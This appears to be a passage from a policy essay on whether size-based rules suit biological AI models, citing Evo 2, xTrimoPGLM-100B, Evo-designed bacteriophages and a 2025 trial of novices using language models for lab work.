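The 2022 experiment suggests that a small program can be as hazardous as a large one, at least in what it proposes. Evo 2 is better evidence, because it is a very large model that still performs at chance on some tasks involving the viruses its developers left out of its training data. Its training used about 20 times as much computation as the 2023 threshold. A much smaller model trained on the right data could presumably do better on those tasks. If so, a rule based on size would flag the wrong model.

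Larger models do perform better at some tasks. xTrimoPGLM-100B beat smaller models on most standard tests of protein modelling. According to Epoch AI, the leading models that learn from raw protein sequences use about ten times as much computation as specialised models that predict a single property, and developers would not pay for that without some benefit. A large model is also a better base for fine-tuning, since it has already learned general patterns and needs fewer new examples. Size therefore probably widens the range of tasks a model can do, while the danger of any one ability depends more on data and on whether the design works outside the computer.

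There is little evidence on how often these tools' designs work, and what exists comes from harmless research. Researchers used an Evo model to design new viruses that attack bacteria, which doctors might one day use against infections. Sixteen of the designs worked, about 5.6 per cent of those tested, which implies that the team had to build and test nearly 300. A laboratory with skilled staff can do that, and it is far easier than a nuclear test. Users of a biological model can therefore correct its mistakes by experiment, which someone who stole weapons-simulation codes could not do. But the experiments still require specialists and have to be done outside the design tool.

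Large general models may add a separate risk here, because a chatbot can try to explain to a beginner how to run an experiment, which a protein designer does not do. A 2025 trial gave novices access to language models for laboratory work and did not find the improvement that people had hoped for or feared. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND later studied the participants' conversations with the models. The models had often given wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing that held the novices back. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes.
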